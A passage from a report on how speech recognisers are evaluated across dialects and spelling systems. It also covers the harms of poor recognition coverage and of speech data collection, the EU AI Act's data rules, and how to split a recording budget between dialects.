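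They tested this with a recogniser trained on Bokmål. Its WER was 23.8% on the Norwegian part of FLEURS, which is mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on the Common Voice part, which is mostly Nynorsk. Its deletion and insertion rates were each about the same on both sets, so nearly all of the increase came from substitutions, most of which were Bokmål spellings of the right word.

The same problem affects suffixes and English loanwords in many Indian languages. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, transcribers' corrected references differed from the original human transcripts by an average WER of 20.4%. Some of this difference comes from unclear audio and transcribers' mistakes, and some may come from machine errors that transcribers left in when correcting a draft. Even so, a recogniser could match one careful transcriber exactly and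 still have a high error rate against another.

The researchers' remedy is to list the accepted forms of each word or phrase and score the output against whichever combination fits it best. Here is a sentence adapted from their English example, with the accepted forms in brackets:

the [passbook / pass book] for account [five six eight / 568] is in the blue [coloured / colored] [catalogue / catalog]

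Suppose the reference uses the first form each time and the recogniser writes "the pass book for account 568 is in the blue colored catalog". Ordinary scoring counts two errors for "pass book" (a substitution and an insertion), three for the number (a substitution and two deletions) and one each for "colored" and "catalog". That is seven errors in 13 words, or a WER of 53.8%. When scoring allows all the accepted forms, there are no errors.

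If the recogniser had written 569, ordinary WER would also be 53.8%, because replacing three words with any single number counts as three errors. The tolerant method counts one error, for the wrong account number. Besides lowering the score, it distinguishes harmless differences from a mistake that could send someone to the wrong account.

A language model proposed variants for the lists, and 61 native-speaking transcribers corrected them. Corrections took 1.2 minutes per utterance, compared with 2.4 minutes for a new transcript. Accepting these variants lowered the error of the best system, a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's Canary model, by 6.3 points on average. In Malayalam, its error fell from 30.1% to 16.0%.

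Accepting variant spellings also narrowed the gap between systems on Tamil, where Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Canary by 17.4 points with one accepted spelling and by 4.3 with several. Gemini often spelled words differently from the reference, so a team comparing the two by ordinary WER would have greatly overestimated the difference in accuracy.

Another way to allow for variation is to collect several transcripts of each recording. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Hindi, using 10.9 hours of spontaneous speech from 1,062 people in 102 districts. Speakers described pictures in the language they use at home, and transcribers from the speaker's district wrote three independent transcripts of each clip. The three were identical for only 0.6% of clips, and for 75.5% they still differed after the researchers removed punctuation and annotation marks.

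A word in a recogniser's output counts as correct if it matches any of the three transcripts. Adding a second transcript lowered the average WER of ten systems from 24.8% to 19.7%, and adding a third lowered it to 17.8%, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. With three transcripts, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a WER of 12.3%. The human transcripts had a WER of 6.6% when the researchers scored each set against the other two.

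The researchers also ran five of the systems on Lahaja, an earlier Hindi test with 132 speakers, and the ranking was different. The two tests share only 12 districts and differ in style, so the comparison does not show which difference changed the ranking, but it does show that a good result on one Hindi test does not guarantee a good result on another. The Vaani transcripts also mark English words, so the effect of code-switching can be measured. One Hindi recogniser got 12.8% of Hindi words and 28.3% of English words wrong, while Google's Chirp 3 got 10.2% and 12.8% wrong.

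### When tolerant scoring forgives too much

A scoring method that accepts variants can also accept mistakes. The simplest way to accept variants is to delete marks from both transcripts before comparing them, but the harm this does depends on the language. QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard*, for Arabic and English, removes Arabic vowel marks, which does little harm because most Arabic writing omits them.

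In Yoruba, the marks separate different words. Gali and Muhammad (2026), in *Yo-ByT5*, give the example of *igba*:

| Spelling | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *igbá* | calabash |
| *ìgbà* | time, period |
| *ìgbá* | garden egg |
| *igba* | two hundred |

A scoring program that ignores the marks treats all four as the same word, so a recogniser could write "two hundred" for "calabash" and the program would count no error. Such ambiguity is common in Yoruba. In a collection of about a million words, 85% of words carried marks, and 32% of the distinct unmarked forms had at least two readings.

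People can often work out the right word from context, and Yoruba speakers often leave out the marks in social media posts, so an unmarked transcript may be adequate for a phone message. But software that reads the text aloud or translates it needs the marks and cannot always restore them. Gali and Muhammad's program for restoring them from the text alone got 14.9% of words wrong. Reporting WER both with and without the marks, as Keli and colleagues did for Ewe, is therefore more informative than reporting only one.

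General-purpose clean-up rules can cause the same problem. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* notes that earlier researchers found some text-normalisation programs delete vowel signs from Indian scripts. A recogniser that gets one of these vowels wrong is then scored as correct.

Lists of variants are safer than deletion because someone has to decide on each form, but their quality depends on who decides. In *Voice of India*, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the 14 systems tested, wrote the lists and then pruned them. The researchers flagged any unlisted wording that at least four of the eight best systems agreed on. People reviewed the cases where the meaning differed most and added the wording if the audio was ambiguous. This could correct faulty references, but it could also count mistakes that several systems share as correct. Many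 recognisers replace dialect words with similar-sounding standard ones, as the Garhwali and Bengali tests showed, so agreement between systems is weak evidence of what dialect speakers said.

For *Vimarsha*, the researchers took candidate spellings from the output of several recognisers, and 133 people then confirmed, removed or added forms. Pulikodan and colleagues tested directly whether their method was too lenient. It can combine words from different transcripts into a sentence that no transcriber wrote, so they had people listen to 242 clips and check the combined version, which was correct for 241. However, they checked only the output of the best system, and a weaker recogniser might benefit more from the flexibility.

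### Spelling, dialect and language planning

A scoring program can count two spellings of a word as correct only if someone has decided that both are legitimate. When a language has an established standard, schools and governments have already made most of these decisions through language planning. When it has none, the dataset's creators often make them instead.

Lau and colleagues show this with Taiwanese Southern Min, also called Taiwanese Hokkien. For most of its history, people rarely wrote it. Writers now use Chinese characters, romanised spelling or a mix of the two. Taiwan's education ministry published recommended characters between 2007 and 2009, but by early 2025 speakers had still not settled on one system.

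The Common Voice contributors explained that most speakers are not fluent readers of the language. Among those who are, some can read only characters and others only romanised text. The contributors therefore wrote each prompt in both scripts so that anyone who could read either one could take part, which was a sensible choice for recruitment.

The transcripts made the recordings very hard to use because they contain every word twice, once in characters and once romanised, while speakers read each prompt only once. A recogniser that wrote every word correctly in characters would still have an error rate of around 50% because it would miss the romanised half. Most prompts are also single words or short phrases, like dictionary entries, and only 48.3% of the 21 hours of audio contains speech. Training on these recordings would not prepare a model for long sentences, and testing on them would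 give little evidence of how well it handles conversation.

Prompts in characters alone or romanised text alone would have excluded people who read only the other script. The choice of script also affects the text a finished recogniser produces, and so which form of the language its users see. Lau and colleagues conclude that building such a dataset is a form of language planning, and that teams should treat it as one.

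They recommend that teams survey how people speak and write the language before recording, work with native speakers and linguists to choose the dialect, script and level of formality, give contributors detailed instructions, and publish these decisions with the data. They admit that small teams may lack the linguists and native speakers this requires. Detailed instructions may favour one group's spelling, but test scoring can still accept other spellings.

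Teams make similar decisions with much less discussion. Nigerian Pidgin has no standard spelling, and Ogun found "they", "de" and "dey" in the training transcripts for words that sound alike. Ogun changed them all to "dey", the most common of the three, which made the training data more consistent. The test transcripts kept their original spellings, so "dey" counts as an error wherever a test transcript has "they".

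### Accents on a public leaderboard

Many developers choose a recogniser by its position on a public ranking, so the accents in the ranking's test data influence which systems they adopt and what companies try to improve. The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, has had more than 710,000 visits since September 2023. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the paper describing it, concludes from earlier comparisons that no single dataset or error measure is enough.

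English speakers are in the opposite position to Norwegians on this ranking, because the scoring program converts British spellings to American ones before counting errors. Accent is harder to correct for. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) warns that results on existing tests do not show how well a model handles different accents. It points to collections that could help, including one with about 200 hours of read English in more than 100 African accents.

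Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of private recordings that the leaderboard added in May 2026. The recordings cover American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents and include both read and conversational speech. The site shows separate averages for each style and for American and non-American accents. Keeping the recordings private makes it harder for companies to train on them, but the companies that supplied them also sell speech data to developers, so some models may have trained on similar recordings. The leaderboard therefore leaves the private recordings out of its main average unless a visitor chooses to include them.

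Hugging Face does not publish a score for each accent, because developers could then tune their models to one of them. This protects the ranking but hides differences that matter to a particular user. A system could do well on Canadian and British speech and badly on Indian speech, and the non-American average would not show the gap.

*Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced that the leaderboard had added two more accents on 6 November 2026. The change could matter to many people, since Ogun puts the number of Nigerian English speakers at 178 million. But it covers only English, so it doesn't show developers how well a system recognises Yoruba, Hausa or Egyptian Arabic. A company choosing a recogniser for callers in Lagos would need the Nigerian score on its own, because averaging it with scores for Canadian and Australian speech could make a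 poor system look acceptable.

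## How poor coverage harms speakers, and how collecting speech can harm them

A recogniser's errors harm speakers once a service depends on its transcripts. Suppose a clinic replaces its receptionist with a system that takes bookings by voice in Swahili. Most callers get an appointment on the first try. A caller whose accent was rare in the training data hears the system read back the wrong day, so they repeat their request more slowly or imitate the accent of the capital. After the third attempt, some of these callers hang up and walk to the clinic, and others never call again. If the system doesn't read the day back, the caller travels to the clinic and finds no booking for that day.

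Research on fairness usually distinguishes allocative harms from representational harms. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai et al., 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, applies this distinction to speech. Allocative harms deprive a group of resources or opportunities. They range from worse service, such as having to repeat every request, to the loss of a job or a university place. Representational harms demean a group or treat it as if it did not exist. The clinic's callers could suffer both, because they lose a day when a booking is missed, and constant correction may make them feel that they speak Swahili badly.

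### No support, nominal support and poor support

Some speakers never get a transcript because the service has no recogniser for their language. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that this may happen to speakers of Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole, and that WER cannot measure the exclusion because there is no output to score. A company can even lower its average error by dropping a language that it recognises badly. But the exclusion is easy to see, so a health agency whose phone system has no Wolof option knows that it still needs a person who speaks Wolof.

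Poor coverage is harder to notice when a product lists a language but cannot transcribe the way its customers speak it. In ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), an article on low- and middle-income countries, the language nonprofit CLEAR Global says that developers usually build Portuguese models for the European or Brazilian variety, and that these models fail users in Angola and Mozambique. The article gives no error rates, and CLEAR Global has an interest in the argument because it collects speech data itself. But measurements elsewhere are consistent with its claim, such as Omnilingual's poor results on Luganda in AfriSwitch. An agency that trusts the list of languages may close its staffed phone line before testing the replacement on local callers.

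With poor support, a system works for most speakers of a language but much less well for others, as IndicConformer worked less well for Kannada speakers in northern Karnataka. An agency may miss the problem if it tests the system only on its own staff. *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026) reports that researchers and local vendors in South Africa have warned about imported voice agents that misinterpret the country's accents and languages. The vendors sell competing products, so their warnings justify testing the imported systems on South African callers but do not prove that the systems fail.

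### Misheard questions in a farming service

Digital Green, a development nonprofit, runs FarmerChat, an AI assistant that has answered millions of questions from small-scale farmers, many of whom have limited literacy and ask by voice. In *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to spoken questions in Hindi, Telugu and Odia. A commercial recogniser transcribes the recording, and a language model answers the transcript as if the farmer had typed it.

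The recogniser often replaces farming words with others that sound similar. These are some of the most common replacements in Digital Green's recordings:

| Farmer's word | Transcript | Change in meaning | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *davā* | *dāvā* | Medicine or pesticide becomes a claim | 335 |
| *khād* | *khādya* | Fertiliser becomes food | 194 |
| *bīj* | *bīch* | Seed becomes in-between | 153 |
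| *ropne* | *rokne* | Transplanting becomes stopping | 88 |
| *mūng* | *munh* | Green gram, a crop, becomes a body part | 74 |

The language model answers whatever text it receives, so a farmer whose question is misrecognised gets fluent, confident advice on a different question, with no sign that anything went wrong. Singh and colleagues used a language model to compare one recogniser's transcripts with human ones. By this measure, the meaning of the question was lost in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest. High-noise recordings were about four times as common in Odia as in Hindi, so Odia speakers' questions were probably lost more often.

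Ordinary WER does not measure this harm well. In an earlier Hindi test by the same organisation, the system with the lowest WER came fifth when errors on farming words counted for more, so a team that chose by WER could have given farmers worse advice.

FarmerChat is a documented case of worse service, but Singh and colleagues did not track whether farmers acted on the wrong answers or separate errors by dialect. Much of the trouble came from noise and from other people talking, which happened in about one recording in five, often because a relative or a field worker was helping the farmer use the app. The coverage problem they describe is in recording conditions and vocabulary, since most Indian training speech is read or broadcast in fairly clean conditions. Isolating the farmer's voice helped most. Together with their other processing steps, it cut WER by a relative 16% to 23% for three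 commercial recognisers, without retraining them. A check to stop bad transcripts from reaching the language model has been designed but not built.

### The evidence from American English

Most of the direct evidence of harm concerns English, mainly in the United States. The founding study is Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matching the clips by age, gender and length. All five systems made nearly twice as many errors on Black speakers:

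| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (lowest error) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (highest error) | 45% | 23% |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% |

The averages understate how much more often Black speakers got unusable transcripts. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript useless, 23% of the clips from Black speakers had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. That rate is about 14 times as high, although the average error for Black speakers was less than twice that for white speakers.

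Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. The recognisers' vocabularies contained 98% to 99% of the words each group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases. They concluded that the acoustic models, the parts that interpret sound, caused the gap, and recommended more varied training data. In a sample of 150 clips, speakers who used more features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect of American English, had higher error rates.

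The Black speakers came from North Carolina, Washington and Rochester, and the white speakers from two places in California. This weakens the comparison, because region and recording project differed along with race. The link with dialect features was found among Black speakers alone, which makes it less likely that recording quality explains the whole gap. The recognisers are also long out of date, so the figures do not describe current products.

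Mengesha, a member of Koenecke's team, worked with researchers at Google on a follow-up study of how speech recognition errors affect people. For *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African American users kept a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. Of the 30, 28 said they changed the way they spoke to make it work, and 23 felt frustrated when it failed. One participant's phone called the wrong person, and another's message came out with the opposite meaning. Several felt that developers had built the technology for white Americans, while five blamed their own speech. The study deliberately recruited people who thought their way of speaking caused errors, so 28 out of 30 can't be taken as the rate among African American users in general.

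A larger survey reached other groups. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, questioned 215 regular users of voice technology in four places. Most were Black in Atlanta, Black or French Creole on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic or Black in Miami Beach, and Native American in Tucson. Liang (2026), in *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, the dissertation that includes the study, gives the share who reported each experience:

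| Experience | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44.2% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Self-consciousness about their speech | 17.4% | 36.1% | 25.6% | 44.0% | 27.4% |
| Repeating themselves | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Asking another person to operate the device | 10.5% | 21.3% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 21.9% |
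| Stopping use of the technology | 47.7% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 49.8% |

The survey did not include speakers of mainstream American English, who also repeat themselves to their phones, so it cannot show how much of this behaviour comes from dialect. The figure for stopping use is also ambiguous because every participant still used voice technology regularly. Many of those who reported stopping probably meant that they had given up on one device or task. The sample did not include people who had abandoned the technology. The Tucson group had only 25 people, and the researchers recruited through community centres, a university and a conference of Black engineers rather than at random.

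The interviews document demeaning treatment most clearly. One Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Navajo speaker in Tucson described feeling inferior and always asking what they had done wrong, even though they knew they were not at fault. Neither error rates nor a corrected transcript would show this harm.

Changing one's speech may not prevent recognition errors. Li-Fang Lai and colleagues studied speakers of Appalachian English, a regional variety that many Americans look down on, and traced half of the vowel errors on southern Appalachian speech to a regional shift in how people pronounce vowels. In later work, summarised in the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors*, recognisers still made errors on speakers who said they adjusted or suppressed their accent, and most of those errors came from the shifted vowels. Lai suggests that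 people can change the words and features they notice but have little conscious control over their vowels.

Few studies connect the size of an error gap with the severity of the harm. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, found that technical researchers measure gaps, while user-experience researchers describe frustration and mistrust but mostly do not measure gaps. It is therefore not known what share of people would give up on speech recognition because of, for example, a ten-point gap.

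### Jobs, tests and medical records

Children lost opportunities at school because of their dialect long before schools had speech software. Mengesha and colleagues describe a Michigan case in which a school wrongly placed eleven African American children in special education because teachers' judgements and standardised tests did not reflect the children's command of English. A court ruled that the school had broken federal law.

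Automated scoring could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. They also cite evidence that a test taker's first language affects automated scores on English speaking tests, which universities use for admission.

Better transcripts may not solve the problem. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave higher scores to American and British speakers than to Chinese and Nigerian ones, even though everyone read the same script. A company could therefore remove every recognition error from its interview system and still have a scoring model that marks down a Nigerian accent. The study did not involve real applicants, so it shows how a candidate could lose a job this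 way, but not that anyone has.

In health care, recognition errors can enter a permanent record. *Decoding disparities* compares four systems on conversations between home-care nurses and Black and white patients. The best, a general-purpose Amazon recogniser, had an average WER of 59% and a median of 39%. Its WER was 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than 11, mainly because it attributed words to the wrong speaker. Short utterances are important here because patients often answer a nurse in a word or two. If a nurse asks about chest pain and the patient says no, a record that swaps the speakers could be worse than no record.

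Transcription errors can also harm people who never see the transcript. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues describe software that transcribes prisoners' phone calls. They consider its transcripts likely to be less accurate for Black prisoners, which could lead staff to treat them differently. Prisoners can't correct errors by repeating themselves, because nobody reads the transcript back to them.

### When an error gap becomes a harm

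Two groups can have the same error rate but suffer different harm. Suppose a phone service fails on 30% of requests from some district. If passing noise causes the failures, the chance that a caller fails three times in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so nearly everyone gets through by the third attempt. If the failures come from an accent that 30% of the callers share, those callers never get through. Real services fall between these two cases. Operators should therefore track how many people never complete a task, as well as the average error.

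The harm also depends on whether people have another way to get what they need. In the Liang survey, 69% of participants outside Atlanta sometimes did the task by hand when the technology failed. Typing a message instead is irritating for people who can do it, but many women in parts of Mozambique cannot. There, according to government figures cited in the ICTworks article, 81% of women cannot read and only 20% understand Portuguese. A relative can help them use the service, but the relative then hears a question that might be about a pregnancy or a debt.

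People who give up on a speech recogniser also stop contributing recordings. A company that retrains its recogniser on users' recordings will collect less and less speech from the groups it serves worst, and its measured error may fall because those speakers have left.

A weak recogniser can still be better than none. Farmers in the noisiest FarmerChat recordings got their question through intact 78% of the time and lost its meaning 10% of the time. Let *B* be the benefit of a right answer and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with getting no answer. Ignoring the questions that came through in part, the service helps on average when

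0.78*B* > 0.10*L*,

which holds as long as a wrong answer costs less than about eight times what a right one gains. For the quietest recordings, the limit is about 14 times. Advice on when to sow probably passes this test, while advice on how much pesticide to mix might not. The calculation assumes that the answer is right whenever the question survives, that farmers follow all the advice they get and that they have nobody else to ask.

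The last assumption matters most because when a clinic dismisses its receptionist, callers lose someone who understood them. The new system therefore has to be compared with that person, not with having no service. Keeping a staffed line open protects the callers whom the recogniser serves worst. Reading the request back also lets callers catch errors before anyone acts on them. The participant in the diary study whose phone rang the wrong person asked for a spoken confirmation before the call.

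### What recording can cost the speakers

The usual remedy for poor coverage is to record more speech from the people left out, which creates new work and risks for them.

A recording can't be anonymous in the way a survey form can, because friends and neighbours may recognise the voice. CLEAR Global warns that this risk of identification matters especially in conflict zones. Contributors need to know whether the recordings will be public, whether companies may use them, and whether anyone may build a synthetic voice from them. They also need to know that if they withdraw later, the team can delete its own copy of a recording but can't recall copies that others have downloaded or easily remove the recording's effect on a trained model. CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* guides teams through speech collection from planning to publication.

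Labels such as home area, age and gender help researchers measure gaps between groups, but they also make speakers easier to identify. If a corpus listed ten home areas, five age bands and two genders for the 600 or so speakers of Cornish, each of the 100 combinations would contain six speakers on average, and some would contain only one. A team can reduce this risk by publishing broad regions and keeping exact places in a restricted file. Recordings of impaired speech need even more care because they reveal something about a person's health. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) describes a pilot in Akan, in a region with too few speech therapists, where a recogniser could help people whom strangers find hard to understand. Building it requires those people to disclose more about themselves than other speakers do.

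Paying speakers is partly a matter of fairness, since a company may profit from their recordings for years. In the Liang survey, 75.5% of participants said they would give voice samples to improve recognition of their dialect, from 61.9% in Atlanta to 88.1% in Miami Beach, even though more than half felt excluded by the technology. This goodwill is useful to developers but easy to exploit, because participants answered before anyone had proposed terms. Liang cites earlier work with Black and Brown communities that stresses compensation and a share in decisions. However, payment may attract people who misstate their dialect, and hourly pay rewards a few contributors for recording a lot, which narrows the corpus.

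Better recognition also makes surveillance cheaper. A police force that can't afford to hire people to listen to thousands of calls in a minority language could afford software that transcribes them. Inaccurate transcripts can lead to unfair treatment of prisoners, but accurate ones would extend the monitoring of prisoners. A persecuted minority may reasonably decide that it is safer without a recogniser for its language, and people who treat every unsupported language as a gap to fill will overlook that argument.

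Recordings can also be used to imitate the speaker. Lin and colleagues describe companies using professional voice actors' recordings without permission to train synthetic voices that then replace them. The problem is different in small communities, where one enthusiast often supplies most of the speech. If a synthetic Cornish voice were trained on a single reader, many listeners would recognize that person. Limiting how much each speaker records gives little protection, since some current systems can imitate a voice from a short sample. Asking for separate consent for speech recognition and voice synthesis protects speakers more, as long as users of the data respect it.

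Finally, a small community has few people to share the work. In English audiobooks, gains levelled off at 120 speakers, which would be one in five of all Cornish speakers. Liang cites an estimate that transcribing an hour of fieldwork recordings can take 50 or more hours of expert labour. At that rate, ten hours of speech would take 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks, from the few people who write the language well. They may also be its teachers, so transcribing can leave them less time to teach children the language.

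Speakers can be represented in a corpus without being well served by a system trained on it, as *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper uses the term "diversity-washing" for inclusion that hides unequal treatment or bypasses a community's consent. For example, a company could record a few hundred dialect speakers, advertise their inclusion and never publish its error rate for that dialect. A contributor's agreement can require the company to test its system on the dialect and report the error rate.

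### Who controls the recordings

Some communities build their own systems so that they can decide how others use their speech. Teleki and colleagues give two examples: Masakhane, a network that develops language technology by and for Africans, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that has built speech recognition for the Māori language. Te Hiku Media wrote its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. The organisation acts as guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Outsiders need permission to use them, and the benefits should return to Māori. Te Hiku Media would probably refuse anyone who wanted to build a surveillance tool or sell products based on the language back to its speakers.

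There are also strong arguments for open release, which lets anyone download the recordings. Outsiders can check a company's claims only if they have suitable speech to test on. Koenecke and colleagues could audit five companies because linguists had already recorded and transcribed interviews with Black speakers in three places. Open data also lets a team with little money build on other people's work, and it remains available if the organisation that made it closes. Digital Green has published its evaluation recordings and a list of about 18,000 farming terms under a licence that requires only credit, so other farming services can use them.

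Releasing recordings openly is very hard to undo, and those with the most computing power gain the most from it. A community that publishes its speech can't later refuse a use it dislikes. Controlled access keeps that choice, but every request takes staff time, and the restrictions are hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on. Someone must also decide on the community's behalf, and an association in the capital might approve uses that speakers of a rural dialect would reject.

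Teams can combine open release with restricted access. They can publish a test set whose speakers have agreed to its release and require permission to use the other recordings, or release a trained recogniser without the recordings. Communities can also charge for their data, which Teleki and colleagues note is now possible on the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets. For a language with millions of speakers and many contributors, open release with separate consent for voice synthesis seems a reasonable default. A small community with an organisation it trusts has more reason to keep control of its recordings, because each one is easier to trace to a person and the community has fewer ways to repair a mistake.

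### The EU rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act will require the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. *Article 10 data and data governance* also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and to take account of the geographical setting. Developers can combine datasets to meet these requirements, so each one may be narrow if together they cover the users.

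The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the rules on high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers set these later dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published, so developers still had no official standard for deciding how many speakers of a dialect are enough.

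Annex III lists systems that select job applicants, mark students, decide who qualifies for public benefits or sort emergency calls. Speech recognition by itself is not on the list. A recogniser inside an automated interview system would probably have to meet the rule, while a general dictation app would not. The Act also exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, and a developer might argue that transcription is one.

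Checking for gaps between groups can require information that the law treats as sensitive, such as ethnic origin. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes a new Article 4a that allows developers to process such data to address bias, but only when it is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

Article 10 could help an Irish speaker from Ulster being interviewed in Irish by an automated system, or a Senegalese applicant speaking French in Paris. It does not apply to a farming service in India that is not offered in the EU. It also does not require anyone to support a language, so a company that finds Maltese too expensive to cover properly can comply by leaving it out.

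## How to divide a fixed recording budget

The EU rule requires representative data but sets no number of hours for any group. A team with money for 90 hours of speech and two dialects to cover must decide for itself how to split them. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) worked out a general answer to this problem for machine learning. They tested it on images, book reviews, and records of students and incomes, but not on speech, so it can help a team reason about its budget but provides no measured results for speech recognisers.

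### A formula for each group's error

Rolf and colleagues model the error of a group *g* as the sum of three terms:

error of *g* ≈ σ²·*n*_g^(−*p*) + τ²·*n*^(−*q*) + δ.

For a speech corpus, *n*_g is the number of hours recorded in the group's own dialect and *n* is the number of hours in the whole corpus. The first term is the error that only the group's own recordings can reduce, such as mistakes on its local words. A large σ² means the dialect needs many hours, and the exponent *p* sets how fast the error falls as hours are added. Speech from any speaker reduces the second term, because all the dialects share most of their sounds, spelling and vocabulary. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much the team records, because of problems such as inaudible speech or faulty reference transcripts.

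With 90 hours in total, the second and third terms are the same however the team divides them. Only the first depends on the split. If *s*_g is the group's share of the users, the average of the first terms is

Σ *s*_g·σ²·*n*_g^(−*p*).

At the best split, moving an hour from one dialect to another no longer lowers this average, so an extra hour must be worth the same everywhere. An extra hour for group *g* lowers the average by about *s*_g·*p*·σ²·*n*_g^(−(*p*+1)). If σ² and *p* are the same for every group, setting these gains equal gives

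*n*_g proportional to *s*_g^(1/(*p*+1)).

Suppose that 80% of users speak the majority dialect, 20% speak the minority dialect, and *p* is 1. Dividing 90 hours of recording in proportion to population gives the majority 72 hours and the minority 18. The formula uses the square roots of the shares, which are in the ratio 2 to 1, so it gives 60 hours and 30. Compared with the proportional split, the minority's own-data term falls by 40% (18/30 = 0.6) and the majority's rises by 20% (72/60 = 1.2). The average of the two, weighted by share of users, falls by 10%.

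The minority gets more than its share of the recordings even though the aim is only to lower the average error. Its recordings are scarce, so each extra hour reduces its error more, and this outweighs the smaller number of people who benefit. Rolf and colleagues prove that with k groups that have equal parameters, any group making up at most 1/k of the population should get at least its population share of the data. A larger group can also get more than its share. With four groups of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, the formula gives the second group about 35% of the hours and each of the smallest about 6%.

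### How much the exponent matters

Setting *p* = 1 makes the arithmetic easy and is correct for one simple statistical model that Rolf and colleagues analyse, but their real datasets gave much lower values, from about 0.02 to 0.54. Speech recognition also seems to have a low exponent. Banga and colleagues cite a finding from the original Whisper research that WER halves with every sixteen-fold increase in a language's training hours, which corresponds to *p* = 0.25 across languages. Within one language, the Kinyarwanda results for 50 to 1,400 hours give about 0.17.

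Both estimates assume that δ is zero. If five points of the Kinyarwanda error were impossible to remove, the rest would fall faster, with an exponent of about 0.38. The table shows how the best split of 90 hours changes with *p*, compared with recording in proportion to population:

| *p* | Majority hours | Minority hours | Majority's own-data term | Minority's own-data term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
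| 1 | 60.0 | 30.0 | +20% | −40% | −10% |
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 25.6 | +6% | −16% | −1.6% |
| 0.25 | 67.7 | 22.3 | +2% | −5% | −0.2% |

With a low exponent, the best split is close to the population shares and hardly improves the average over proportional recording. Moving well past the best split also makes the average only a little worse. With *p* = 0.25, giving each dialect 45 hours would lower the minority's term by 20% compared with proportional recording and raise the majority's by 12%, while the average would rise by only 4%. Rolf and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where the average error stayed nearly flat over a wide middle range of splits while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. A team can therefore often choose its split to help the worst-served group with little loss of average accuracy.

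### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only above some minimum amount of data for each group. With no hours, the first term becomes infinite, but a real recogniser still gets some words right, as the Irish models trained without Ulster speech did for Ulster speakers. The formula cannot estimate how much worse recognition gets for a dialect that is left out, so a team has to measure this or guarantee every dialect a minimum amount of data.

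The assumption of equal parameters is also doubtful. In regional Bengali, dialects with about the same number of hours can have very different error rates. When σ² differs between groups, the best split is proportional to (*s*_g·σ_g²)^(1/(*p*+1)), so a dialect that is harder to learn gets more hours. Rolf and colleagues found that *p* also differed between groups, in which case this formula no longer holds.

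The second term is also weak because it treats an hour of any other dialect as equally useful, whereas related dialects helped one another unequally in the Irish removal tests. Extra data can even reduce accuracy. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin cancer recognition model on images from several studies, the largest of which contained only benign cases. Leaving that study out removed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images but raised accuracy on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

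### Four rules for dividing the hours

The next table applies the formula to the 80/20 population with *p* = 1. It uses an illustrative σ² of 360, so a dialect with 18 hours of data has an own-data error of 20 points. The other two terms would add the same amount to every complete row.

| Rule | Majority hours | Minority hours | Majority error | Minority error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
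| Largest group only | 90 | 0 | 4.0 | Not defined | Not defined |
| Proportional to population | 72 | 18 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Lowest average error | 60 | 30 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Equal shares | 45 | 45 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Recording only the largest group gives its speakers the best recogniser the budget allows, which suits a pilot or a service that only they will use.

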